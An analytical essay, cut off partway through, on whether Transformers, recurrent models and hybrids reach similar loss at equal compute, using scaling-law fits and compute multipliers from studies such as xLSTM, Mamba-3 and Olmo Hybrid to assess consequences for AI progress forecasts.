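# If Different Architectures Perform Alike at Equal Compute and Data: What Follows for AI Forecasting

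## The question, and how architectures are compared

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers choose its architecture, which is the set of operations the network applies to its input, their order and how they are connected. Most well-known language models use the Transformer, an architecture that dates from 2017. Researchers have also built models on quite different principles, and several perform about as well as a Transformer when trained on the same text with the same compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used in training).

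This is a bit surprising. A Transformer can look back at every earlier word of a document each time it predicts the next one. A recurrent model, the main alternative, has a memory of fixed size and must discard information as it reads, so we would expect one of the two to perform much better.

Some people draw a large conclusion from the near-tie. If design matters so little, the pace of AI progress comes down to compute and data, and a forecaster who can project those two need not worry much about somebody inventing a better architecture. As an argument with premises, it runs like this:

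1. Different architectures reach nearly equal loss (the average error in predicting text) with equal compute and equal data.
2. Loss largely fixes capability, so two models with the same loss can do roughly the same things.
3. The architectures that people have tried so far are a fair sample of those that people, or AI systems, could find.

Therefore compute and data set the limits of progress, and a breakthrough in design is unlikely to upset forecasts.

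jbetker (2023), who had spent almost a year training generative models at OpenAI, gives a strong version of the idea in the blog post *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*. In it, jbetker writes that a model's behavior doesn't depend on its architecture: "It's determined by your dataset, nothing else." But the claim covers only models with enough parameters and training time, so it concerns the behavior different designs end up with. A forecaster wants to know how much compute they take to get there. jbetker describes everything besides the dataset as a means of delivering compute efficiently. A design that delivered it ten times as efficiently would end up with the same behavior but still make a forecast badly wrong.

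The premises need different kinds of evidence. Premise 1 is an experimental claim, so the first evidence to consider is experiments that trained Transformers, recurrent models and hybrids of the two side by side. Premise 2 fails if models with equal loss perform differently on important tasks. Evidence on whether premise 1 holds at untested scales comes from theories of why the rate of improvement might not depend on design, and from reports of designs whose advantage grows with compute. Those reports also bear on premise 3, as does the record of how much past progress came from better design. The conclusion also treats data as being as important as compute, which needs a separate check. How forecasts should account for design, and what a breakthrough would have to look like, depend on the answers.

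### Tokens, loss and training

Before training, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, such as common words, fragments of rarer ones and punctuation marks. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in the widely used GPT-2 tokenizer) a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1/4 gives a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0. The reported loss is the average over a large body of text, and lower is better.

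Training lowers that number. The model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, start as random values. The training program runs a batch of text through the model, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats with the next batch.

A loss value is meaningful only for a particular text and tokenizer. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) warned in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that some constants in their formulas had no fundamental meaning for this reason. A fair comparison of architectures therefore uses the same text and tokenizer throughout. Patel and Han compared datasets as well as model designs in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), so they could not use loss and scored their models on benchmark questions instead.

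### The main families

A Transformer's main operation is attention. For each position, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current query with the keys of all earlier positions and averages their values, weighted by how well each key matches. Information can therefore pass directly from any earlier token to the current one. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples it. A Transformer alternates attention with a small network that processes each position separately.

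A recurrent model processes a sequence one step at a time, and the compute it needs grows only in proportion to the sequence's length. The classic example is the LSTM (long short-term memory), introduced in 1997. An LSTM must finish each step before starting the next, so it makes poor use of chips that do thousands of calculations at once. Newer recurrent models such as Mamba and Gated DeltaNet avoid this problem by using simpler, linear updates that chips can process in parallel during training. In Gated DeltaNet, the memory is a table of numbers. At each token, the model scales the numbers down slightly, partly erases the value stored under the current key, and writes in a new one.

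The saving in memory is large. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Olmo Hybrid*, a study led from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), that a standard attention layer in a model of 7 billion parameters needs 512 MiB to store its keys and values for a text of about 32,000 tokens. A Gated DeltaNet layer needs about 1 MiB, however long the text is. But a memory of fixed size cannot hold everything, so recurrent models have trouble copying or looking up details from far back in the text.

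A hybrid model uses attention in some layers and recurrence in others. Olmo Hybrid, for instance, repeats three recurrent (Gated DeltaNet) layers followed by one attention layer. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that this design is meant to combine precise recall from the attention layers with efficient tracking of a changing situation from the recurrent ones.

A mixture of experts replaces the small network at each position with many parallel ones, the "experts", and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Most of the parameters are unused for any given token, so the model can be very large without needing proportionally more compute to run. Developers can combine this with attention, recurrence or both, because it doesn't change how positions exchange information.

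### A formula for loss

To compare models across sizes, researchers fit a scaling law, a formula that gives loss as a function of model size, data and compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 Transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

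Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can be certain what word comes next. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The coefficients A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The loss above E is called reducible loss.

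The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published were inaccurate, partly because their fitting program stopped too early and partly because of rounding. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

Training compute depends on the same two quantities:

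C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of FLOPs. The 6 has a simple origin, which Kaplan and colleagues set out. Running one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice that, 4N. The sum is 6N per token and 6ND for D tokens. This rule leaves out the query-key comparisons inside attention, which hardly matters for short texts but understates what a Transformer costs on long ones. For a mixture of experts, N has to mean the parameters that actually run on each token.

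Hoffmann and colleagues tested their analysis by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs. The corrected formula gives a loss of about 1.97 for Chinchilla. The irreducible term, E, accounts for 1.82 of that, so only about 0.16, or 8%, is reducible.

For any given C there is a best split between N and D. A model that is too big for its budget is trained on too little text, and one that is too small cannot make full use of its training text. If developers always choose the best split, the reducible loss falls in proportion to C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β). The corrected constants give γ ≈ 0.18 and the original ones about 0.155. A convenient value between them is 1/6, which follows if α and β are both 1/3, as Liu and Gore (2026) argue on theoretical grounds in *Neural Scaling Universality*.

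### The compute multiplier

In a matched comparison, researchers train two architectures on the same data with equal compute and equal care in tuning. A procedure that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Transformers works for other designs too. Fix a compute budget, train models of several sizes on as many tokens as the budget allows, and keep the lowest loss. Then do it again with a bigger budget. (Hoffmann and colleagues used nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs.) The result for each architecture is a curve of loss against compute, which Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, write as

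L(C) = E + A(C/C0)^(−γ)

C0 is any convenient reference budget, and A is now simply the reducible loss at that budget.

A useful way to compare two such curves is to divide the training compute one architecture needs to reach a given loss by the training compute the other needs. This ratio is called the compute multiplier. If a Transformer needs 1.25 times the compute of some new design, the new design has a multiplier of 1.25 over the Transformer. Many researchers call the same quantity compute-equivalent gain, a term that *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) applied to enhancements added after training. Forecasters often multiply the actual compute by the multiplier to get what Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calls effective compute.

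It is hard to tune different architectures with equal care. The best learning rate, which controls the size of each update during training, differs between architectures and between model sizes, so an architecture will look worse than it is if experimenters train it at a rate better suited to another. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared LSTMs with Transformers and tried eight learning rates at each of eleven model sizes for every architecture. They acknowledge that a more extensive search might still have improved the LSTM's scaling.

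Equal compute is ambiguous as well. Researchers can estimate compute with the 6ND rule, count operations directly, or measure chip hours, and these measures may disagree for designs that use hardware differently. Merrill and colleagues adjusted the shape of their hybrid until it roughly matched the Transformer in parameters (7.0 billion against 6.8 billion) and training speed.

### Coefficients and exponents

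Suppose reducible loss is proportional to C^(−1/6), where C is compute, and a new design has a multiplier of 2 at every scale, equivalent to doubling the compute. Reducible loss then falls by about 11%, since 2^(−1/6) ≈ 0.89. Halving it would take 2^6 = 64 times the compute.

For Chinchilla, an 11% cut in reducible loss would lower the total loss from about 1.97 to 1.96. Most people looking at a chart would call a difference of less than 1% a tie, yet one design needs twice the compute to match the other, which is an enormous amount of money in a frontier training run. Two designs with "nearly equal loss", as in premise 1, can therefore differ substantially in the compute they need. The difference can be even larger if the exponent is smaller. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a γ of 0.093 to their small Transformers, and at that value doubling the compute removes only 6% of the reducible loss,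 while halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times the compute.

A multiplier that stays at 2 at every budget comes from a difference in coefficients. On a log-log plot of reducible loss against compute, the new design's line is then parallel to the old one. A difference in exponents gives the lines different slopes.

Suppose two designs, P and Q, tie at C0, and P's compute exponent is γ while Q's is 1.1γ. If developers train Q with budget C, its reducible loss falls by a factor of (C/C0)^(1.1γ). To match that, P needs a budget C_P for which (C_P/C0)^γ = (C/C0)^(1.1γ), so C_P/C0 = (C/C0)^1.1. Dividing by C/C0 gives Q's multiplier over P, which is (C/C0)^0.1. This multiplier depends on the ratio of the exponents but not on the value of γ. The last column below does depend on γ, and is calculated with γ = 1/6.

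| Q's compute, relative to the tie at C0 | Q's multiplier over P | Q's reducible loss, compared with P's at the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.0 | equal |
| 10× | 1.3 | 4% lower |
| 1,000× | 2.0 | 11% lower |
| 100,000× | 3.2 | 17% lower |

Someone who tested both designs at C0 and at ten times C0 would probably report that architecture makes no difference. A scale-up of 100,000 times is also plausible. Epoch AI found a gap of about that size between the largest experiments behind one influential estimate of algorithmic progress and the training budgets to which the estimate was extended.

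Even with careful fitting, a 10% difference in α between two architectures would be hard to tell from noise. That difference would be 0.035, while Besiroglu and colleagues put a standard error of about 0.02 on α, and a comparison with fits of that quality would include an error of that size for each architecture. Extrapolation adds its own error. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and found that it predicts loss less accurately as the gap in compute widens.

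The dispute is over whether a new architecture can change the exponents or only the coefficients. Chen and colleagues describe it as "conventional wisdom" that design generally changes only the coefficients, and Liu and Gore argue that generic mechanisms fix the current exponents. But Chen and colleagues also report designs that improve the exponent, and Gundlach and colleagues found a steeper exponent for Transformers than for LSTMs.

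If the conventional wisdom is right, a better architecture reduces the compute needed for a given level of performance by a fixed factor, and one well-run test at any affordable scale is enough to measure that factor. If the gain instead depends on scale, small tests can be badly misleading. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical case of an improvement worth 2× at 10^15 FLOPs and 1,000× at 10^25. This requires scaling exponents with a ratio of only about 1.3, and researchers would have to test the design at many scales to predict it.

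## Transformers and recurrent models trained side by side

xLSTM is a modern relative of the LSTM that chips can train in parallel. To compare it with the Transformer, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, trained 672 models: 292 Transformers and 380 xLSTMs, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Their largest runs used 8.5 × 10^22 FLOPs, about a seventh of Chinchilla's budget. Beck and colleagues presented the work in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

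All the models were trained on the same filtered web text with the same tokenizer. Most processed the text in stretches of 8,192 tokens, known as the context length, and some used 2,048 or 16,384. The Transformers followed the design of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

### From training runs to a multiplier

For the core of the study, Beck and colleagues applied the fixed-budget procedure of Hoffmann and colleagues to both architectures, with five budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^20 FLOPs. Getting from those runs to a multiplier takes three more steps:

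1. At each budget, plot loss against model size. The points form a U, because the smallest models have too few parameters and the largest see too little text. Fit a parabola and take its lowest point.
2. Fit a power law through the lowest points. With a budget of C FLOPs, the best Transformer has about 0.0023 × C^0.575 parameters and the best xLSTM about 0.012 × C^0.547.
3. Read off the compute multiplier at equal loss.

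Beck and colleagues don't report the result of the last step, but we can calculate it from their fits. When they plotted loss against model size, the best models of both designs fell close to a single line. So at 1 billion parameters, the best Transformer and the best xLSTM have about the same loss, and the ratio of their training budgets is the multiplier.

| Parameters of the best model | Transformer's budget (FLOPs) | xLSTM's budget (FLOPs) | xLSTM's multiplier |
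|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 3.6 × 10^19 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 2.1 |
| 1 billion | 1.8 × 10^20 | 9.0 × 10^19 | 2.0 |
| 2 billion | 5.9 × 10^20 | 3.2 × 10^20 | 1.9 |
| 8 billion (extrapolated) | 6.6 × 10^21 | 4.0 × 10^21 | 1.7 |

xLSTM is ahead by about a factor of 2, and its lead seems to shrink slowly with scale. A second set of runs points the same way. Here Beck and colleagues fixed the number of training tokens per parameter, at ratios from 22 to 2,200, and fitted loss as proportional to C^(−η). They got η between 0.047 and 0.050 for Transformers and between 0.046 and 0.047 for xLSTM. (These values are far below the γ of about 0.18 given earlier because this formula doesn't subtract the irreducible loss first.) A slightly larger exponent would let the Transformer catch up in the end, but the difference is too small to rely on, and a separate fit at a context length of 2,048 gives xLSTM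 a steady lead.

### Counting the FLOPs of attention

Beck and colleagues warn in their conference slides against using the rule C ≈ 6ND to compare different classes of model, because it leaves out attention's query-key comparisons. They count the operations directly instead.

An attention layer has several heads, which are parallel copies of the attention operation. In each head, comparing one query with one key takes about 2k operations, where k is the length of the key. Adding in the weighted value takes 2v, where v is the length of the value, and turning the match into a weight takes about 5. A text of T tokens has T² pairs of positions, but each position looks only backwards, so half of them drop out. With h heads, one pass through the layer therefore costs

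T² × h × (k + v + 2.5)

One of the Transformers in the study has 1.42 billion parameters, 24 layers, 16 heads, and keys and values of 128 numbers each. At a context length of 8,192 tokens, attention adds about 0.8 billion operations per token, or 29%, to the 2.8 billion that the parameters require. It adds 7% at 2,048 tokens and 57% at 16,384. xLSTM processes the text in chunks of 64 tokens during training, so its compute per token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

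This choice of accounting changes the result a lot. At 2 billion parameters, the best Transformer trains on 38.1 billion tokens and the best xLSTM on 27.8 billion. The 6ND rule assigns both designs the same compute per token, so for this pair of models it would give a multiplier of only 1.4 instead of 1.9.

Context length matters for the same reason. Beck and colleagues also fitted each context length separately. For models with 2 billion parameters, those fits imply multipliers of about 1.8 at both 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, and 2.6 at 16,384. The fits rest on fewer budgets, and they assume that the two designs share a line at every context length, which Beck and colleagues showed only for 8,192. Still, attention takes more compute per token as texts get longer, so we would expect a larger lead on long texts even without these fits.

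Even the way researchers count parameters can distort comparisons. Kaplan et al. and Hoffmann et al. disagreed about how fast model size should grow with compute. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) cites work by Pearce and Song that traces much of the disagreement to whether the count includes embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. If this choice can shift an exponent within one architecture, its effect could easily be mistaken for a difference between architectures.

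### Newer recurrent designs

The lead is much smaller in *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, March 2026), which compares Transformers with four kinds of recurrent model at four sizes, all trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. It reports perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The multipliers below are rough conversions that assume loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), as in the xLSTM study.

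| Design | Perplexity, 180 million parameters | Multiplier over the Transformer | Perplexity, 1.5 billion parameters | Multiplier over the Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16.89 | 1 | 10.51 | 1 |
| Mamba-2 | 16.76 | 1.06 | 10.47 | 1.03 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 16.52 | 1.17 | 10.45 | 1.05 |
| Mamba-3 | 16.59 | 1.14 | 10.35 | 1.14 |
| Mamba-3 (MIMO) | 16.46 | 1.20 | 10.24 | 1.25 |

The Transformer comes last here, by a small margin. Mamba-3's multiplier is the same at both ends of an eightfold range of sizes, which is consistent with the design changing only the coefficient of the scaling law. The MIMO variant does more arithmetic on the same memory at each step, but the table doesn't account for this because Lahoti and colleagues matched parameters and tokens, not FLOPs.

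The context length in these runs was 2,048, where attention takes little compute. That can't fully explain the small gap, because xLSTM's implied multiplier at 2,048 was still about 1.8. xLSTM may be a better design than Mamba-3. Or the Transformers in the xLSTM study may have been weaker than they could have been, since Beck and colleagues adapted their training recipe from one they had developed for a large xLSTM.

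Other results are also consistent with rough parity. In 2024, Shen and colleagues applied the fixed-budget method to several designs without standard attention, at sizes from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* describes the scaling they found as broadly similar to the Transformer's. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) compares a recurrent design with its predecessors at 168 million, 421 million and 1.47 billion parameters. The newest version kept its lead as the models grew, so recurrent designs are still improving, but the experiment doesn't show how they compare with Transformers.

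### Uneven tuning and hardware speed

Another comparison shows how much the result depends on the set-up. In *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), Hatamizadeh and colleagues also trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of the same educational text. On a test text from Wikipedia, their Transformer had a perplexity of 19.22 and Gated DeltaNet had 16.40. The same rough conversion gives a multiplier of about 3, whereas Lahoti and colleagues found the two almost level.

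The test texts differ, which may explain part of this. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also used the same peak learning rate for every design, which may have suited the recurrent models better than the Transformer.

The ranking of recurrent designs also varies between studies. Lahoti and colleagues measured a higher average benchmark score for the basic Mamba-3 than for Gated DeltaNet (56.4% against 55.8%). Hatamizadeh and colleagues, using a slightly different set of questions, found Gated DeltaNet ahead by 52.1% to 51.4%. In each study, the researchers' own new design scored highest. The xLSTM study also comes from developers of xLSTM. This pattern can arise without cheating, because people naturally spend more time getting their own model to work than getting the best out of a rival. The published leads of new designs are therefore probably somewhat overstated.

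When Beck and colleagues gave larger models larger batches of text per update, the loss curves at a fixed compute budget shifted, which would have distorted the estimate of the best model size, so they went back to one batch size for each budget. They also tuned learning rates only at selected model sizes, because a full search at this scale would have taken too much compute.

Two designs can use the same number of FLOPs and take very different amounts of time to run, because chips reach their full speed only on certain operations, mainly large matrix multiplications. Lahoti and colleagues timed their 1.5-billion-parameter models against a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. The Llama model processed a text of 2,048 tokens in roughly half the time Mamba-3 took, and it was still faster at 16,384. When the models also had to generate text, Mamba-3 was faster, finishing in about a seventh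 of the time at 16,384 tokens. A developer who cares about the cost of serving users could therefore prefer a recurrent model even if it has no advantage in training.

The same problem arises within the Mamba-3 family. The MIMO variant took about 20% longer than basic Mamba-3 to process 2,048 tokens, which is much like the forward pass of a training step. Its advantage over basic Mamba-3, about 1.1 in the rough conversion, could disappear if we counted chip time.

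### Older comparisons, and designs that fell behind

The idea that architectures perform alike comes in large part from one figure in *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, December 2023), which plots scaling curves for models of about 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The figure includes two Transformers, one built like GPT-3 and a stronger one called Transformer++, which uses higher learning rates and newer components from Llama and PaLM. Mamba was the first design without attention to match Transformer++. Some results for two older recurrent designs, RWKV and RetNet, are missing at a context length of 8,192 because no efficient implementation existed.

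One reader in a forum discussion estimated from the figure that the compute needed for a given loss varied by only about 6× across the GPT-3, Llama, Mamba, Hyena and RWKV designs. A sixfold difference is not small, though, and part of it is between GPT-3 and Llama, which are both Transformers.

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) found much larger differences in an earlier study, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. They trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The best design changed with scale. The Evolved Transformer, produced by an automated search, was slightly ahead of the ordinary Transformer at the smallest size and behind it at the largest.

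Every model trained for the same number of steps, but some designs needed far more compute per step than the Transformer to reach a similar loss. Lightweight convolutions, which combine each position with its near neighbors, almost tied with the Transformer at the smallest size, with a loss of 2.50 against 2.47 for the same compute. But the largest convolutional model reached a loss of 1.75, which a Transformer matched with about a seventh of the compute per step. Performer, an early attempt to make attention use less compute, did worse. Its largest version used almost nine times the compute of a small Transformer and still had a higher loss (2.16 against 2.02).

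Tay and colleagues used one optimizer and learning-rate schedule throughout, and they caution that they scaled their largest mixture-of-experts model poorly, so tuning may explain some of their results. But its effect would have to be large to account for all of a sevenfold gap that was almost absent at the smallest size.

### Are the published designs a fair sample?

These failures raise the objection that the agreement between architectures is a selection effect. Researchers usually test an idea on small models and drop it if it does badly. Few will pay for a large training run of a design that is already far behind, and fewer still will write a paper about it. The designs that get a full scaling study are therefore those that had already come close to the Transformer. The forum reader who gave the 6× estimate thought this probably explained most of the agreement.

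Such selection occurred in a search by AI agents. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, had sixteen agents propose new recurrent designs over 80 rounds. Reviewer agents could reject a proposal before any training, and a design had to take less than 1.2 times as long per training step as the baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2. Designs that passed were trained with equal FLOPs, so those that used more FLOPs per token trained on fewer tokens. The agents recorded their failures, which is better than the usual practice in research. But every candidate was a modification of the same baseline, and only the best was scaled up from 150 million to 1.3 billion parameters, where it beat Gated DeltaNet-2.

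One reply to the objection is that selection hides designs that did badly, while a forecaster mainly worries about missing one that does much better. Someone who found a design that needed a tenth of the compute would have every reason to scale it up and become famous. None of these comparisons contains such a design, which is some evidence that it's hard to find, however many bad designs went unpublished. I think this reply is right but has two gaps.

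A company might keep its best design secret. And a design that outperforms others only at large scale would look mediocre in a small test, so researchers would drop it.

Another reply is that if researchers had merely kept designs that happened to perform alike at one small size, we would expect their performance to diverge as the models grew, as it did for convolutions and Transformers. But Mamba-3 kept nearly the same multiplier from 180 million to 1.5 billion parameters. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the range is short and researchers decide what to publish after seeing the whole curve.

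The sample is also narrow in a way that neither reply addresses. xLSTM and Mamba-3 keep the overall layout of a Transformer and replace the attention layers. In the 1.42-billion-parameter models of the xLSTM study, about 57% of the parameters are in the small networks that process each position separately, and about 14% convert tokens to numbers and back. Both designs have these parts in the same form, so the comparison is between two ways of using the remaining 29%. That makes near-equal loss less surprising, and the result gives rather weak support to premise 3, that the designs tried so far are a fair sample.

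### How alike is "alike"?

For models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, the successful recurrent designs have multipliers over the Transformer ranging from about 1.03 (Mamba-2, on short texts) to about 2.6 (xLSTM, at a context length of 16,384). At 2,048 tokens the range is about 1.0 to 1.8, and the upper end probably depends partly on who did the tuning. The designs in the 2023 figure span a factor of about 6, and the designs that failed in 2022 needed seven to nine times the Transformer's compute or more. "Alike" therefore means within a factor of about 2 on texts of ordinary length, for designs that had already passed smaller tests.

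## Models that mix attention and recurrence

Developers build hybrids to combine the exact recall of attention with the low compute needs of recurrence. Several companies have spent large training budgets on them, so hybrids are a more serious rival to the Transformer than any purely recurrent design.

### How a hybrid works

The memory of a Gated DeltaNet layer is a matrix, S. For each token the layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q, as attention does. It also computes two numbers between 0 and 1: α sets how much of the old memory to keep, and β sets how strongly to overwrite it. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, write the update at token t as

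S_t = α_t S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. The layer's output is S_t q_t.

To see what the update does, suppose the layer looks up the current key straight afterwards. Keys have length 1, so k_tᵀk_t = 1 and the result is

S_t k_t = α_t(1 − β_t) S_{t−1}k_t + β_t v_t

This is a blend of the value previously stored under that key and the new one. If β_t is 1, the new value replaces the old one, and if β_t is 0, the layer writes nothing and the memory fades a little. Values stored under keys at right angles to k_t also only fade. But in Olmo Hybrid a key has 96 numbers, so each matrix can hold at most 96 keys at right angles to one another. Beyond that, entries start to interfere, which is why the model needs attention for exact recall.

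Merrill and colleagues use a slight variant in Olmo Hybrid. They double β_t in the erasing term, which lets the layer flip the sign of a stored value.

Many other hybrids share Olmo Hybrid's 3:1 ratio of recurrent to attention layers, but the exact ratio seems to matter little. Merrill and colleagues compared several at about 1 billion parameters, scoring models by the number of bits they need per byte of benchmark text (lower is better):

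| Design | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.682 |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 0.677 |
| Gated DeltaNet and attention, 1:1 | 0.674 |
| Gated DeltaNet and attention, 3:1 | 0.669 |
| Gated DeltaNet and attention, 7:1 | 0.675 |
| Mamba-2 and attention, 3:1 | 0.698 |

The choice of recurrent layer matters more. The Mamba-2 hybrid beat the Transformer at all six smaller sizes, from 60 to 760 million parameters, but lost to it at 1 billion, so the results at smaller sizes did not predict which would do better at the largest.

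### Olmo Hybrid's training run

Ai2 trained Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter Transformer, on about 6 trillion tokens. It then trained Olmo Hybrid on a similar amount of text, keeping most of the design but replacing attention with the recurrent Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of the layers. The hybrid reached Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens. It matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, with 49% fewer.

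The two models use about the same compute per token, so these savings correspond to compute multipliers of 1/0.65 ≈ 1.5 for loss and 1/0.51 ≈ 2.0 for MMLU. On six other benchmarks, the hybrid needed 19% to 58% fewer tokens, which gives multipliers from 1.2 to 2.4. Even for one pair of models, the multiplier depends a lot on what we measure.

The hybrid mostly outperformed Olmo 3 on benchmarks. At the end of pretraining, it led on math (27.0 against 23.3) but trailed on code (17.1 against 19.6). After mid-training, a shorter stage on higher-quality text, it led in every main category, though only narrowly on code (32.9 against 32.1). On RULER, which tests recall from long texts, it scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, against 70.9 for Olmo 3. More than half of that gain came from a different method of adapting the model to long texts. With Olmo 3's method, the hybrid scored 76.9.

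Ai2 also turned both base models into assistants with nearly the same recipe, which it had developed for Olmo 3. After the first stage of this training, the hybrid scored higher on MMLU (80.5 against 74.9) but lower on the AIME 2024 math competition (66.2 against 69.6). Merrill and colleagues think training data adapted to the hybrid could improve its reasoning scores.

This comparison isn't fully matched. Olmo Hybrid trained on a better data mix, which Ai2 had made for the larger Olmo 3 32B. It also used a different learning-rate schedule and batches twice as large in mid-training. Early tests with the old mix showed similar trends, but they covered only the beginning of training. A modest part of the 35% could well come from the data.

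The baseline, Olmo 3, is also unusual because three quarters of its layers use sliding-window attention, which covers only the last 4,096 tokens. Ai2 replaced those layers with recurrent ones, so the run compares recurrence with short-range attention. Both models have full attention in the remaining quarter of their layers.

### The small-scale study

In a second experiment, Merrill and colleagues used the same data and settings for every design. They trained a Transformer, a pure Gated DeltaNet model and the 3:1 hybrid at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. For each size they recorded the loss at five points, from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter. They then fitted the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the 35 measurements for each design.

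The fitted exponents were statistically indistinguishable. The Transformer had an α of 0.25 and a β of 0.21, and the hybrid had an α of 0.23 and a β of 0.22. This fits the view that design changes only the coefficients, but the test is weak because the 95% interval for the Transformer's α runs from 0.14 to 0.34, which is far too wide to reveal a 10% difference in exponents.

With so much uncertainty in the exponents, the other constants were also poorly determined. Merrill and colleagues therefore fixed both exponents at 0.22 for every design and fitted the rest again. Now the data coefficient B was clearly lower for the hybrid, at 83.7 against 94.9, with intervals that did not overlap. If nothing else differed, the two designs would have equal loss when 94.9/D_T^0.22 = 83.7/D_H^0.22, where D_T and D_H are the tokens that the Transformer and the hybrid train on. Then

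D_T/D_H = (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8

A 12% lower coefficient thus means that the Transformer needs 1.8 times as much text, because loss falls so slowly with data.

However, the Transformer had the lower irreducible loss in the same fit, at 1.55 against the hybrid's 1.58. This gap of 0.03 is the same at every scale, while the benefit of the hybrid's lower B shrinks as the amount of text grows, so the hybrid's lead eventually disappears. The original fit, with free exponents, gives a different result. The table compares the two fits. Its multipliers are rough calculations from the published fits, with compute taken as 6ND and split optimally between model size and text.

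| Budget (FLOPs) | Transformer's loss (free fit) | Hybrid's loss (free fit) | 95% interval for the difference | Hybrid's multiplier (free fit) | Hybrid's multiplier (fixed exponents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.57 | 3.46 | −0.19 to −0.05 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 10^20 | 2.78 | 2.71 | −0.10 to −0.04 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 10^22 | 2.31 | 2.27 | −0.14 to +0.06 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The 35 measurements per design are consistent with both a steady multiplier of 1.7 and one that falls to about 1 by 10^24 FLOPs. The interval for the difference in loss includes zero at 10^21 FLOPs and above.

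For the 7-billion-parameter run, the fixed-exponent fit predicts almost the same loss for Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, about 2.15. The actual losses were 2.17 and 2.14, much closer to the free fit's predictions. Unless the better data mix produced most of that gap, the hybrid keeps its advantage up to at least about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOPs.

Merrill and colleagues also project that the token savings grow with model size, from 1.3× at 1 billion parameters to 1.9× at 70 billion. This is weak evidence that the advantage increases with scale, because the projection holds the target loss fixed at 2.474, the best that any model in the small study reached. A 70-billion-parameter Transformer would reach that loss after only 9 billion tokens, about one token for every eight parameters. Chinchilla used twenty tokens per parameter, and nobody would train such a large model so briefly. The projection is also very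 uncertain, since 3 billion parameters is the only one of its six model sizes with an interval that rules out zero savings.

### Other comparisons of hybrids

In 2024, Poli and colleagues introduced mechanistic architecture design (MAD), which screens candidate layers on small synthetic tasks, such as recalling a token from earlier in a sequence. They then trained more than 500 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Their best hybrids had lower loss than both Transformers and Mamba at equal compute.

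Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion at Meta. They combined attention with Mamba-2, either in alternating layers or side by side within a layer, and trained models of up to 3 billion parameters. The hybrids beat the pure designs by up to 2.9% in average accuracy on benchmark questions. In tests of compute-optimal scaling, the slope for hybrids fell between those of the Transformer and Mamba, which gives no sign that mixing the two creates a new and steeper kind of scaling.

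Their result conflicts somewhat with the Olmo study, in which the Mamba-2 hybrid performed worse than the Transformer at 1 billion parameters. Merrill and colleagues had to add extra components to their Mamba-2 layers to make them competitive, so small set-up choices may explain the disagreement.

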